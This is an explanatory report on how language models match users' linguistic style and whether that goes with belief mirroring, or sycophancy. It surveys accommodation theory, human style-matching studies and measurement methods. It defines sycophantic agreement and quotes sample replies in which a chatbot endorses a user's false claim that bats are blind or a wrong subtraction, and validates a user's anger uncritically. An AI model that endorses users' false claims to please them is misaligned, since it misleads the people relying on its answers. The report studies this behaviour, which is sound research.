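# Linguistic style accommodation in language models and its link to belief mirroring

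## What style accommodation and belief mirroring are

People in conversation pick up each other's words, sentence structure, pace and tone, mostly without noticing. Linguists call this accommodation. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do something similar with their users, and researchers now study it with methods built for human dialogue, as *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) does. Models also tend to endorse a claim because the user has made it. This is belief mirroring, and it affects what a model asserts rather than the style of its answer. Whether style accommodation leads to belief mirroring is an empirical question that only makes sense if the two are defined separately.

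Suppose an irritated user types, "ugh my brother keeps saying bats can see. theyre BLIND, everyone knows that. tell me im right". The user's claim is false, but the mistake matters little. A model could answer in four ways.

| | Endorses the claim | Corrects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the user's style | "ugh, brothers. yeah you're right, bats are totally blind, they just do the sonar thing" | "ugh, brothers. he's got you on this one tho, bats can see fine. lots of them just use sonar too" |
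| Keeps to a formal style | "You are correct. Bats are blind and navigate by echolocation." | "That is a common misconception. Bats can see, and many species also navigate by echolocation." |

All four replies are fluent and plausible, so style and endorsement can in principle vary independently. In practice, a model might still produce only two of these combinations, agreeing whenever it is casual and correcting whenever it is formal. A single reply also can't show whether a model is accommodating style or mirroring belief, because both terms describe a difference between the reply this user got and the reply a different user would have got. For example, a chatbot that writes in lower case to everybody has not accommodated this user, and a chatbot that tells everybody bats are blind has not mirrored anyone's belief.

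### Communication accommodation theory

Communication accommodation theory is the older account of why people adjust their speech. The social psychologist Howard Giles began it in the early 1970s as a model of accents and of bilingual speakers' switches between languages. *Communication Accommodation Theory* (Giles and Ogay, 2007) defines convergence as adapting one's communicative behaviour to become more like the other party. Speakers may converge in speech rate, accent, pausing, length of utterance or smiling. For example, during the Watergate hearings John Dean, formerly President Nixon's counsel, shifted the formality of his language towards that of four senators who were questioning him. Divergence means accentuating the differences between oneself and the other person, and maintenance means keeping the same style whatever the other person does.

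Giles and Ogay put the desire for approval first among the motives for convergence. People tend to like those who resemble them, so a speaker who sounds more like the listener can expect to be liked and respected more. A shared style also makes communication more effective and the other person more predictable. As evidence for the approval motive, *Communication, context, and consequence* (Giles, Coupland and Coupland, 1991) cites findings that speakers who scored higher on need for social approval converged more towards their partner's loudness and pause length. Salespeople in Taiwan converged more to their customers than the customers did to them. Giles and colleagues concede that much of the case is indirect, because the wish to make a good impression is inferred from the fact that convergence makes one. They also accept that practical goals explain some convergence better than a wish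 to be liked does.

Speakers usually diverge because of group identity. In an experiment by Bourhis and Giles, people learning Welsh in a language laboratory answered survey questions from a very English-sounding speaker, who called Welsh a "dying language with a dismal future". The learners replied with broader Welsh accents than they had used to answer an earlier neutral question, and one woman was silent for a while, then gently conjugated a rude verb into the microphone. But divergence need not be hostile. Giles and Ogay describe a professor who answers a loud, excitable student softly and flatly to coax the student into a calmer style. A chatbot's level reply to an angry user may work the same way. Maintenance is harder to interpret, since a speaker may be insensitive to the other person's style or may be deliberately asserting independence in a low-key way.

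Speakers can also accommodate too much. Younger adults often speak to old people slowly, in simple grammar and with exaggerated politeness, adjusting to a stereotype rather than to the particular listener's abilities. Giles and colleagues report that some nurses used baby talk with residents of institutions in the same way. Residents who could look after themselves found it demeaning, while others with much lower abilities found it nurturing. Whether speech is overaccommodating therefore depends partly on how the listener perceives it. Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), who extend the theory to machines in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, likewise define overaccommodation as the recipient perceiving more adjustment than he or she wanted. Overconvergence in language models is measured differently, by comparing texts without asking readers for their opinions. In *Do language models accommodate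 their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had models take over one speaker's turns in existing dialogues and compared the results with what the human speaker had said. On several features, the models often matched the preceding turn more closely than the person did.

Convergence is rarely complete, and it may not affect every feature of speech. A person who talks at 50 words a minute may speed up to 75 when their partner talks at 100. In one study of conversations between men and women, the women converged towards the men in how many words they used and how often they interrupted, but diverged in laughter. The most relevant case here comes from Montreal in the 1970s, where French Canadian shoppers would use fluent English to ask an English-speaking shop assistant for a French-speaking one. Giles and colleagues described this as convergence in code combined with a message of dissociation.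 The observation was informal, and a request is not a belief, but it has the same structure as the casual reply that tells the user bats can see.

The theory does not strictly separate style from content. Giles and colleagues list opinions among the features that converge, alongside utterance length, gesture and posture. That breadth suits a theory of social distance, but it would make a shift in opinion count as a shift in style, so we could not investigate whether one accompanies the other. In this report, style accommodation therefore means only changes in wording, grammar, length, tone and register (the variety of language that suits a situation, such as formal, casual or technical).

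### Interactive alignment

*Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue* (2004), by the psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod, offers a rival explanation that requires no social motive. Their theory, called interactive alignment, attributes people's tendency to talk alike to priming. When people hear an expression, they activate a mental representation of it. The activation lingers, making them more likely to use the same representation when they speak. According to the theory, this happens because speaking and understanding draw on the same representations.

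Much of the evidence comes from grammar, where people have little reason to imitate on purpose. Dutch speakers who were asked the equivalent of "At what time do you close?" tended to include the "at" in their answer, and to leave it out when the question did. In an experiment by Branigan and colleagues, two people took turns describing pictures, but one of them was secretly reading from a script. After hearing "the cowboy offering the banana to the robber" rather than "the cowboy offering the robber the banana", the real participant tended to use the same structure in their next description.

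The effect grew considerably when the two descriptions shared a verb. Similarly, people were more likely to say "the sheep that's red" instead of "the red sheep" after hearing "the goat that's red" than after hearing "the book that's red". Pickering and Garrod conclude from results like these that alignment at one level of language promotes alignment at the others.

The top level of their scheme is the situation model, a person's working picture of what is being discussed, including who is involved, where and when, what causes what, and what people intend. Garrod and Anderson studied it with a game in which two players in separate rooms described their positions in a maze. Some pairs came to treat the maze as a set of shapes, with names such as "upside down T shape", and others as a network of paths. Both members of a pair ended up with the same approach, and they seldom reached it through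 discussion. On this account, using the same wording led them to picture the maze in the same way.

Researchers disagree about how automatic alignment is. Pickering and Garrod treat priming as essentially effortless, whereas Shintel and Nusbaum (2004), in *Dialogue processing*, object that even the most basic steps of speech perception use cognitive resources. Some findings in *Toward a Mechanistic Psychology of Dialogue* also suggest more than a reflex, because people who merely overheard a description copied its grammar less than the people it was addressed to. If accommodation is a bid for approval, it should vary with who the partner is and what the speaker wants from them, but if it is priming, the last thing said should matter most. Giles and Gardikiotis treat alignment as related to accommodation and group the two for convenience, without trying to decide between the mechanisms. Neither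 explanation can be applied to language models without further evidence. Blevins and colleagues suspect that human and machine convergence have very different mechanisms, since the two follow different patterns from feature to feature.

### A shared picture is not yet agreement

In the theory of interactive alignment, two people can be aligned and still disagree. Pickering and Garrod give the example of two people arguing over whether the Conservatives or Labour should govern Britain. To argue at all, the two must take the party names to refer to the same parties and have roughly the same idea of each party's politics. The correcting replies about bats also depend on this kind of shared understanding, since a model that thought the user meant baseball bats would not be disagreeing with the user's claim.

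Alignment is easier to separate from agreement for judgements of value than for matters of fact. In *Alignment as the Basis for Successful Communication* (2006), Pickering and Garrod say that two situation models align to the extent that they contain the same entities and relations. If one person thinks bats are blind and the other thinks they can see, their models differ, and perfect alignment would remove the disagreement. The theory allows people to converse successfully while disagreeing about a particular fact only because it requires approximate alignment.

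Pickering and Garrod's 2006 paper discusses an abortion trial in which the prosecuting lawyer tended to say "baby" and the defendant "foetus". Each avoided the other's word because using it would have seemed to concede part of the case. Pickering and Garrod suggest that people who speak alike may, to some degree, come to think alike. They present this as speculation and say that nobody had yet shown it, so whether people who match each other's style also agree more is an empirical question.

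### Belief mirroring and its neighbours

Belief mirroring occurs when a model that would otherwise have answered differently endorses a claim or opinion because the user has stated it. The resulting text can be identical to genuine agreement, in which the model endorses a claim it would have made anyway.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, define genuine and sycophantic agreement in a way that can be tested. Let *c* be the user's claim, *y* the model's answer and *y\** the correct answer. The model agrees with the user when *y = c*. This agreement is genuine if the claim is right (*c = y\**) and sycophantic if it is wrong (*c ≠ y\**). For example, if a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic. Vennemeyer and colleagues use only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, so that they don't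 mistake poor subtraction for sycophancy.

That filter lets the correct answer stand in for what the model would have said if the user had not stated a view. Where there is no correct answer, as with most political opinions, one has to compare the model's answers with and without the user's view in the prompt. This comparison also catches a case that the arithmetic grid leaves out, where the model mirrors a true belief by switching from a wrong sum to the right one only because the user stated it.

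Praise is also separate from agreement. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) defines agreement as whether the model adopts the user's position, and praise as how favourably it evaluates the position, the contribution or the person. A model can praise a user while correcting them, as in "Great question, but bats can see". It can also combine praise with agreement, as in an example from Vennemeyer and colleagues where the model calls the user brilliant and then repeats the wrong sum.

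Emotional validation is harder to separate from belief mirroring. The "ugh, brothers" in the two casual replies acknowledges the user's irritation without making any claim about bats. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) treats uncritical mirroring of emotion as a separate type, affective sycophancy, and gives the example of a chatbot telling a user who is furious at a colleague, "You're absolutely right to be that angry". The paper says this amplifies a feeling without reinforcing a distorted belief. That seems too generous. The chatbot could have validated the feeling alone with "That sounds infuriating", but saying the user is right to be angry also judges what the colleague did, and the chatbot has heard only one side.

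A model can also mirror a user's perspective, taking on their outlook without endorsing any particular claim, for instance by framing a neutral summary in terms the user would favour. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain and Park, 2025) measured this perspective mirroring separately from over-agreement, using two weeks of conversation history from 38 people. Perspective mirroring rose only where a model could accurately infer the user's viewpoint from that history.

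Researchers have used the word "sycophancy" for nearly all of this. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found no consistent definition in the literature and warn that this makes results difficult to compare. Uses range from agreeing with a false claim to excessive praise to withholding corrective feedback. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) began with nine candidate facets, including hedging, over-affiliation and excitement, some of which are closer to manner than to belief. A test that counts an excited tone as sycophancy will find that style and sycophancy go together regardless of what the model says about bats. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) is more careful and does not count politeness, warmth, genuine agreement or appropriate empathy as sycophancy on their own. Its definition does include a model that omits a correction or proceeds as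 if a false premise were true. The four replies about bats do not include this case. A reply such as "ugh, brothers. want some bat facts to throw at him?" neither endorses the claim nor corrects it, so anyone measuring belief mirroring needs a rule for such answers before counting begins.

### The three stages of training

Developers train chatbots in stages, and either behaviour could enter a model at more than one of them. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, which makes it good at continuing a document but unreliable at answering questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with suitable answers. In preference training, raters compare different answers, and developers adjust the model towards the kind the raters preferred.

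Blevins and colleagues compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of eight models from the Gemma and Llama families. The pretrained versions generally converged more on the style of the conversation, though the instruction-tuned ones were more likely to repeat proper nouns from the previous turn. They suggest that pretraining teaches a model to match the preceding text closely, while instruction tuning encourages it to add something new. However, the instruction-tuned versions had also gone through preference training, so the comparison doesn't show which of the two stages reduced the convergence.

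## Whether people who match each other's style also agree

Pickering and Garrod speculated that people who speak alike may come to think alike. Researchers can test this indirectly by measuring how closely two people's styles match and then checking whether the pair strike a deal, vote the same way or take the same side. Most researchers count function words, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and conjunctions, which carry grammar more than topic. People seldom notice their own use of these words, and they need them whichever side they argue.

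Studies have linked style matching to agreement in some settings and to deadlock in others, often depending on which person matches the other.

### Liking and attention

In work published in 2002, the psychologist James Pennebaker and Kate Niederhoffer studied students who talked in pairs in private online chat rooms, 130 students in one experiment and 32 in another. The students matched each other's style over whole conversations and from one message to the next. But matching was unrelated to the quality of the conversation, as rated by either the students or outside judges. Pennebaker had initially assumed that people who like each other would match more.

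This bothered Pennebaker until he heard a radio play in which a couple used almost identical language while breaking up, as Krakovsky recounts in *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation* (2013). He decided that matching has little to do with liking and reflects engagement, meaning how closely two people attend to each other, as they do even in a heated argument.

Niederhoffer and Pennebaker also analysed the Watergate tapes, but later accounts of their findings differ. Krakovsky reports that matching was about equal in friendly and hostile conversations. *Linguistic Style Matching and Negotiation Outcome* (Taylor and Thomas, 2008) instead describes poor coordination in the last talks between Nixon and John Dean, when suspicions were high. The tapes are weak evidence either way, since the data covered only 15 transcripts and four speakers, according to *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil,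 Lee and colleagues, 2011).

Studies of speed daters and couples provide better evidence that matching goes with liking. *Language style matching predicts relationship initiation and stability* (2011), by Molly Ireland and colleagues, scored transcripts of 40 speed dates on language style matching (LSM), which measures how similar two people's rates of function words are on a scale from 0 to 1. Both people wanted to meet again in 33.3% of pairs above the median score and 9.1% of the others (the odds ratio for matching was 3.05). These percentages correspond to six of 18 pairs and two of 22, so the finding is based on eight successful dates. The paper also reports that closer matching in the instant messages of 86 couples predicted a more stable relationship.

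Matching may not have produced any of this. In the thesis *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking*, Ireland points out that the two people may have been similar before they spoke. The pattern also doesn't hold for every conversation between partners. In *Language Style Matching in Romantic Partners Conflict and Support Interactions*, which covered 91 couples, partners who matched more while discussing a strain in their relationship found each other less responsive and felt less positive emotion. When couples discussed one partner's personal troubles, more matching went with more positive emotion, according to a summary in *The Cooperation Link* (Richardson, McCulloch and colleagues, 2019).

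### Who matches whom

A pair's LSM score is the same whichever person adjusted their style. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used a coordination score that measures each person's adjustment to the other separately. It measures how much more likely a person's reply is to contain a class of function word when the preceding message contained that class, compared with the person's usual rate. They applied it to 50,389 exchanges between lawyers and Justices in 204 US Supreme Court cases, and to about 240,000 exchanges between Wikipedia editors.

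Lawyers matched Justices significantly more than Justices matched lawyers. Wikipedia editors likewise matched administrators, who have extra powers over the site, more than they matched ordinary editors. Status seems to be part of the cause, because after editors became administrators, they matched others less and others matched them more.

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues then divided the Justices by how they eventually voted. Lawyers matched the Justices who would vote against them more closely than the Justices who would vote for them. Justices, however, matched a lawyer more closely when they would vote for that lawyer. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues explain this by dependence, since a lawyer most needs the votes of Justices who are not yet persuaded. Like the lawyers, Wikipedia editors voting on promotions matched people who had voted the other way more than people who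 had voted the same way (p < 0.05).

The friendly Justices are a closer parallel to belief mirroring than the lawyers, because the Justices who match also agree. But Justices often lean towards one side before the hearing, so their matching may result from a view they already held. Richardson and colleagues describe an earlier study of police interviews in which suspects tended to confess when the interviewer controlled the language and the suspect shifted to match it. A confession isn't a change of belief, though, and suspects may start to match because they have already decided to cooperate.

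### Arguments on the internet

Two studies of online debate asked directly whether people match more when they agree, and they reached opposite answers.

Mukherjee and Liu (2012), in *Analysis of Linguistic Style Accommodation in Online Debates*, analysed 309,376 posts from a debating forum. They took 4,387 pairs of users who had replied to each other at least 20 times, and classed a pair as agreeing or disagreeing if more than 75% of its posts expressed agreement or disagreement, respectively. The 1,141 agreeing pairs matched each other's style more than the 2,676 disagreeing pairs did on 10 of 14 classes of word. The gaps were small. For example, a preposition in one post raised the chance of a preposition in the reply by 2.1 percentage points among agreeing pairs and by 1.8 among disagreeing pairs. Disagreeing pairs matched more on negations (4.2 points against 3.5), "you", words like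 "should" and "could", and words like "but" and "without".

A classifier labelled posts as agreeing or disagreeing based on phrases such as "I agree", "I don't accept" and "you have no clue". These phrases contain some of the pronouns and negations that Mukherjee and Liu then counted as style. The way the classifier identified disagreement may therefore partly explain why disagreeing pairs matched more on negations.

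Van der Pol, Gieske and Fernández (2016), in *Linguistic Style Accommodation in Disagreements*, measured style matching in posts that human annotators had rated for agreement. Disagreeing replies (2,519) matched more than agreeing ones (468) on all eight classes of function word, by 0.22 to 0.37 standard deviations, the opposite of what the researchers expected. This was partly because people who agree often have little to add, and a short reply such as "Well said. I agree 100%" has almost no room for a preposition. When the researchers measured how often the words appeared in each reply, rather than whether they appeared at all, the difference became very small. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Understanding Confounding Effects in Linguistic Coordination*, found that length also explains a significant part of the apparent style matching in earlier studies, because longer messages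 get longer replies.

Length may also explain why the two debate studies disagree. Van der Pol and colleagues compared each reply with everything its author had posted in reply to anyone, which makes a short "I agree" look like a poor match. Mukherjee and Liu compared each reply with its author's other replies to the same person, which may be just as short when the two agree. Either way, how closely two forum users' function words matched was a weak indicator of whether they agreed.

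Matching also does not reliably make a disagreement more pleasant. Van der Pol and colleagues found that annotators rated disagreeing replies as slightly nicer when they matched the other user's style more closely, with correlations below 0.1. For personal pronouns, however, closer matching went with lower niceness ratings. In one exchange, a user wrote that somebody "does have a point" and received the reply "I see. Then you have none?"

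### Negotiations

Ireland and Henderson (2014), in *Language Style Matching, Engagement, and Impasse in Negotiations*, had 64 pairs negotiate over instant messenger. Each pair had 20 minutes to settle four issues and was told to care only about personal gain. Pairs with higher language style matching (LSM) were more socially engaged, but they paid less attention to the task and ended in deadlock more often.

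According to Krakovsky, questionnaires showed that the closely matched pairs did not particularly like each other, which ruled out reviewers' suggestion that they had got on too well and spent the time chatting. Ireland later counted words related to the task of planning a business trip, such as "hotel" and "train". Pairs who used more of these words were more likely to agree, and they matched each other less. This fits the idea that people who focus more on each other focus less on the deal, but the experiment did not manipulate matching, so it cannot show that matching caused the impasses.

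Richardson and colleagues found that the relationship could reverse. They had 80 pairs negotiate eight terms of employment, varying whether the two people were competing or cooperating and whether one of them could see some of the other's priorities. The table gives the average LSM for pairs who settled all eight terms within half an hour and for pairs who did not.

| | Reached agreement | Failed to agree |
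|---|---|---|
| Competing, equal information | 0.83 (12 pairs) | 0.92 (8 pairs) |
| Competing, unequal information | 0.89 (17 pairs) | 0.71 (3 pairs) |
| Cooperating, equal information | 0.86 (13 pairs) | 0.84 (7 pairs) |
| Cooperating, unequal information | 0.86 (13 pairs) | 0.91 (7 pairs) |

The top row is consistent with Ireland and Henderson's result, since their negotiators were also competing as equals. The largest difference in the table depends on just three failed negotiations. When Richardson and colleagues paired speakers at random, the average score was 0.84, which is close to most of the figures above. A high LSM score on its own is therefore weak evidence that two people have adjusted to each other.

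The strongest result in favour of matching comes from hostage negotiations. Taylor and Thomas compared four that ended peacefully with five that did not. Across 18 categories of language, the average correlation between the police negotiator's usage and the hostage taker's was 0.46 in the successful cases and 0.05 in the failures. However, the significance test treated the word categories as the data points, which overstates the evidence from only nine incidents. Turn-by-turn matching hardly differed between the two groups (0.05 against 0.04), but speakers in the failed negotiations echoed each other's negations and focus on the past, while those in the successful ones echoed positive emotion and a focus on the present. The police tended to lead in the successful cases and the hostage takers in the failures.

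Evidence from diplomacy is thin. Taylor and Thomas cite Druckman's study of talks between Spain and the United States over military bases, in which matched use of hard bargaining tactics was associated with positive turning points, but that study concerns tactics rather than function words. Sagi and Diermeier (2017), in *Language Use and Coalition Formation in Multiparty Negotiations*, found that parties who reached agreement in three-way talks had gradually grown more similar in their language. But their method, latent semantic analysis, compares what texts are about, and parties nearing a deal will naturally start talking about the same deal. For small groups, *Linguistic indicators of social dynamics in small groups* reports that matching was associated with members' attraction to the group but not with how many answers the group got right.

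### Aligning with an activity and affiliating with a stance

Some of the confusion arises because listeners can cooperate with a speaker without agreeing. In a 2008 study of storytelling, the conversation analyst Tanya Stivers distinguished aligning with an activity from affiliating with a stance. Listeners align by doing their part in the activity, for instance by letting the teller keep talking and showing that they are following. They affiliate by endorsing the teller's attitude to what happened.

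Suppose a friend is telling you that the landlord has put the rent up again. "Mm-hm" aligns, because it invites the friend to continue without taking a side. "What a crook" affiliates. If you hear the story out and then say, "To be fair, everyone's rent went up", you have aligned but not affiliated. If you change the subject halfway through, you have done neither. (Pickering and Garrod's "alignment" is something else, namely two people having similar mental representations.)

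Matching function words looks more like aligning than affiliating. The lawyers facing hostile Justices were fully engaged in the hearing while opposing the view of the Justice they were addressing. Affiliation is also broader than endorsing a claim. A reply that says "ugh, brothers" affiliates with the user's annoyance, whatever it then says about bats.

### Engagement, rapport and language models

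If matching reflects engagement, it should appear wherever people attend closely to each other, whether they are friendly or hostile. Engagement explains the stalled negotiations, the quarrelling couples and the lawyers better than liking does. Another explanation is that matching builds rapport, which makes the other person more willing to say yes. The best evidence for this comes from deliberate mimicry. In *When Asking “What” and “How” Helps You Win*, Muir, Joinson and colleagues instructed online negotiators to mimic their partner's words, and mimicry went with more rapport and higher joint and individual gains. In *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon*, people with less power who accommodated more made a better impression on their partners. Matching may also influence onlookers. *Mimicry Is Presidential* (2015) links matching an opponent's style in US presidential debates to better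 polling, even though the candidates disagreed with each other.

The two readings are compatible, since engagement could explain when people match and rapport could explain how the other person responds. But they lead to different expectations of a language model. If engagement explains matching, a model should match a user's style about as closely when it corrects the user as when it agrees, given replies of similar length. If models have learned the lawyers' habit from human dialogue, they might match more closely when correcting.

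In the human studies, people become more willing to agree with someone who has matched their style. A user who writes in lower case might therefore accept a correction more willingly if the chatbot also writes in lower case. This rapport explanation doesn't imply that the model will accept the user's claims. Predicting belief mirroring requires the further assumption that whatever makes a model match the user's style also makes it agree, for example because raters rewarded both during preference training. In that case, a model should endorse more false claims in the replies where it matches the user's style more closely, even when the question stays the same.

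## Measuring how closely a model follows a user's wording and grammar

Testing that prediction requires scoring how closely each reply matches the user's style. For wording and grammar, researchers have mostly borrowed two formulas from the study of human conversation, the language style matching score (LSM) and the coordination score. Both are easy to compute, but it is harder to decide what to compare the result with and how to account for long replies. Some findings about language models reverse depending on these choices.

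### The two formulas

LSM compares how often two parties use a class of word, such as prepositions. If *a* is the percentage of prepositions among the user's words and *b* is the percentage among the model's, then

LSM = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*a* + *b*)

If prepositions make up 4% of a user's words and 12% of a chatbot's, the difference is 8 and the sum is 16, so LSM is 1 − 8/16, or 0.5. Equal rates give a score of 1, and the score is 0 if only one party uses prepositions. Researchers usually compute LSM for several classes of function word and average the results. When neither text contains any word of a class, as often happens with short messages, the formula divides zero by zero, and the researcher has to decide whether to count that as a match.

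Swapping *a* and *b* leaves the score unchanged, so LSM doesn't show who adapted. Suppose the score for prepositions rises from 0.5 to 1 over the conversation. The chatbot may have dropped to the user's 4%, the user may have risen to the chatbot's 12%, or they may have met at 8%. Two parties who wrote alike from the start would also score 1 without either having adapted.

The coordination score, which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues used on the Supreme Court, does have a direction. It applies to features that a message either contains or lacks:

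coordination = P(reply has feature | message had it) − P(reply has feature)

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot replies to 100 user messages, 40 of which contain a negation, such as "not" or "never". The chatbot uses a negation in 30 of its replies to those 40 messages and in 15 of its replies to the other 60. Its rate after a negation is 30/40, or 0.75, and its overall rate is 45/100, or 0.45. Its coordination score is the difference between these rates, 0.30.

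The user's score is calculated by pairing each of the chatbot's replies with the user's next message. If 18 of the 45 replies with a negation are followed by a user message that also contains one, the rate is 0.40. This equals the user's overall rate, so the user's score is 0. In this conversation, the chatbot follows the user but not the reverse. A negative score would mean divergence.

### What to compare the score with

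Richardson and colleagues showed with randomly paired negotiators that a high LSM can be unremarkable. Everyone who writes English uses prepositions and articles at broadly similar rates, so researchers need a baseline.

One common baseline is a random message from a different conversation. If a chatbot's reply resembles its own user's message more than this baseline, something about the conversation is responsible, but it may be the topic. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people and a chatbot came to share numbers, route words and expressions of time while working through a navigation task. The paper notes that the task may explain this overlap as much as convergence does. Comparing function words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because anyone giving directions needs many prepositions.

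Another baseline is the reply a person gave at the same point in the same conversation. This holds the topic fixed. A claim of overconvergence requires a human baseline, because overconvergence means matching the other speaker's language more than a person would. But the result depends on which people supplied the replies, since a model that matches more than a radio interviewee does may still match less than a friend would.

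The baseline closest to the definition of accommodation is the same model's reply to a user who made the same request in a different style. Comparing against that reply would hold the topic and the model's own habits fixed. This baseline can't be taken from logs of real conversations, because users with different styles also ask for different things.

### Taking over one speaker's turns

Blevins and colleagues used both the random and the human baseline. They took dialogues from three collections: conversations written for learners of English (DailyDialog), film scripts, and transcripts of interviews on the American radio network NPR. After at least five turns, they instructed a model to continue the conversation, and it wrote the next speaker's replies for the rest of the dialogue. The other speaker's lines stayed unchanged.

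With this design, even a symmetric score like LSM can measure how much the model adapts to the other speaker. That speaker's lines were fixed before the model wrote anything, so any extra similarity must come from the model.

The study tested sixteen models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on three collections of dialogue, for 48 combinations of model and collection. The table shows the share of these combinations in which the model's replies were significantly closer to the preceding turn than each baseline was.

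| Feature | Closer than a random line | Closer than the human reply |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the turn | 81% | 63% |
| Reuse of words from the preceding turn | 85% | 79% |
| Repetition of proper nouns | 100% | 35% |
| Individual classes of function word | 38% to 88% | 10% to 56% |

Models clearly adapted to the dialogue they were continuing. The evidence that they overconverged is strong for word reuse and length but inconsistent for function words, the usual measure of style. The results count how often a difference was detectable, so they don't show how large it was.

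The human baseline was weak in places. In the film scripts, the original reply matched the preceding line better than a random line did on only one of nine classes of function word, auxiliary verbs. Screenwriters invented both sides of these conversations and may have written less matching into them than real speakers show, so a model that beat this baseline did not necessarily match more than real speakers do. The NPR interviews gave a stronger baseline, with human replies matching better than random lines on every class except quantifiers, words such as "some" and "many".

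Some of the apparent overconvergence also came from words the models left out. In one dialogue, a customer says "I will take ten". The human florist offers to add "some baby's breath", while the largest pretrained Llama model asks, "Do you want them delivered?" Neither the customer's line nor the model's reply contains a quantifier, so the pair counts as a match. Only 27% of the human replies contained a quantifier, so a model that rarely uses them will match most of the time without adjusting to the other speaker. Blevins and colleagues found that this Llama model underused quantifiers to a similar degree whether or not the preceding line had one.

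The opposite happened with conjunctions after instruction tuning. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used them more than people did, which made it look less accommodating. Part of the weaker convergence of instruction-tuned models may therefore be a fixed habit of writing fuller sentences. A coordination score would handle both cases better because it subtracts the model's usual rate.

On most measures, the models' replies also resembled the earlier turns of the speaker they were replacing more than those of the other speaker, as the human replies did. Results from turn replacement may therefore not apply to chatbots. A model continuing a script has two speakers' styles to imitate, whereas a chatbot writes as itself and has only the user's style to imitate.

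### Longer replies overlap with anything

Longer replies tend to share more words with a user's message, even when they don't follow its wording. If someone asks "Can I bring my dog?", the answer "Yes" shares no words with the question, while a paragraph about the pet policy will probably contain "I", "can", "bring" and "dog". That paragraph would also share many words with a question about parking. Gao and colleagues found this problem in human dialogue, and it is worse with chatbots because their replies are so long.

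A reply's length can raise or lower its word-overlap score, depending on the denominator. Suppose a message has 10 different words. A short reply has 5 different words, 2 of which are also in the message, and a long reply has 20, 4 of which are also in the message. Dividing the number of shared words by the number of different words in the reply gives the short reply 40% and the long reply 20%. Dividing by the number of different words in the message instead gives them 20% and 40%.

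- As a share of the reply's words, overlap is 40% for the short reply and 20% for the long one.
- As a share of the message's words, overlap is 20% for the short reply and 40% for the long one.

The same pair of replies can therefore suggest that longer replies follow the user less or more, depending on the measure. Studies of instruction tuning have differed in this way. Blevins and colleagues measured the share of a reply's words that were new, and found that instruction-tuned models generally converged less than pretrained ones. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, measured the share of a message's grammar that reappeared in the reply, and found more overlap in instruction-tuned models. Eberstadt used the same generated dialogues as Blevins and colleagues, but only those from DailyDialog.

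Eberstadt represented grammar as a set of rules for building phrases. "The dog chased the ball" uses three rules: a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a noun phrase consists of a determiner and a noun, and this verb phrase consists of a verb and a noun phrase. A program broke every turn down into such rules. For each rule in a human turn, Eberstadt checked whether the reply also used it. The check covered 1,901 places in the dialogues for each of the sixteen models.

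All sixteen models reused more grammar rules from the real preceding turn than from an unrelated one. Pretrained models reused 14% to 17% of the rules, and instruction-tuned models reused 19% to 26%. Every instruction-tuned model reused more than the human replies it replaced. Four of the pretrained models reused slightly more than the human replies, and the other four were indistinguishable from them.

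But instruction-tuned models also overlapped more with unrelated turns they had never seen, because their replies contained more different grammar rules. Replies with about 2.7 times as many different rules had roughly seven times the odds of containing any given rule from the preceding turn. Before Eberstadt controlled for the number of rules in the reply, the odds of reusing a rule were 1.56 times as high for instruction-tuned models as for pretrained ones. With that number held constant, they were 0.60 times as high.

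With size held constant, the odds of reusing a rule were now about 2 to 2.5 times as high for every pretrained model as for the human replies. Five of the instruction-tuned models still exceeded the human replies, but by less, and the three larger Gemma models did not detectably exceed them. So the instruction-tuned models' apparent overconvergence in grammar came largely from their longer replies.

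Total overlap is probably the better figure for studying whether overlap affects how much people like or trust a chatbot, because it is what users encounter when they read a reply. The comparison at equal size is better for deciding whether a model adapts to its user, though it is imperfect because the size of a reply may itself be partly a response to the user. For the largest instruction-tuned Gemma model, only a third of the replies fell within the range of sizes that Eberstadt used for the strictest comparison.

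Neither figure fully separates grammar from topic. Reuse of the real preceding turn was strongest for rare rules, as in human priming experiments. But as Eberstadt notes, rare constructions tend to occur with particular words and subjects, so a reply may repeat them because it stays on topic.

### ChatGPT and its users

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Terra Blevins measured matching in real chats from WildChat, a public log of conversations that users had agreed to share. She took up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages and computed coordination scores for both the user and the model, which was ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For comparison, she scored human dialogues from DailyDialog and from a chat channel where people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. The table gives the scores for English.

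| | ChatGPT | ChatGPT's users | DailyDialog speakers | People asking for help with Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words (average) | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.022 |
| Negations | 0.213 | 0.081 | −0.005 | 0.012 |
| Prepositions | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.019 |
| Common nouns | 0.442 | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.104 |

ChatGPT followed its users about twice as closely as they followed it on function words, and three times as closely on nouns. On average, it followed them more closely than they followed it in every language. For function words, ChatGPT's scores ranged from 0.048 in Portuguese to 0.135 in Italian, while its users' scores ranged from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian. Blevins concludes that ChatGPT overconverges, while people accommodate it about as much as they would another person.

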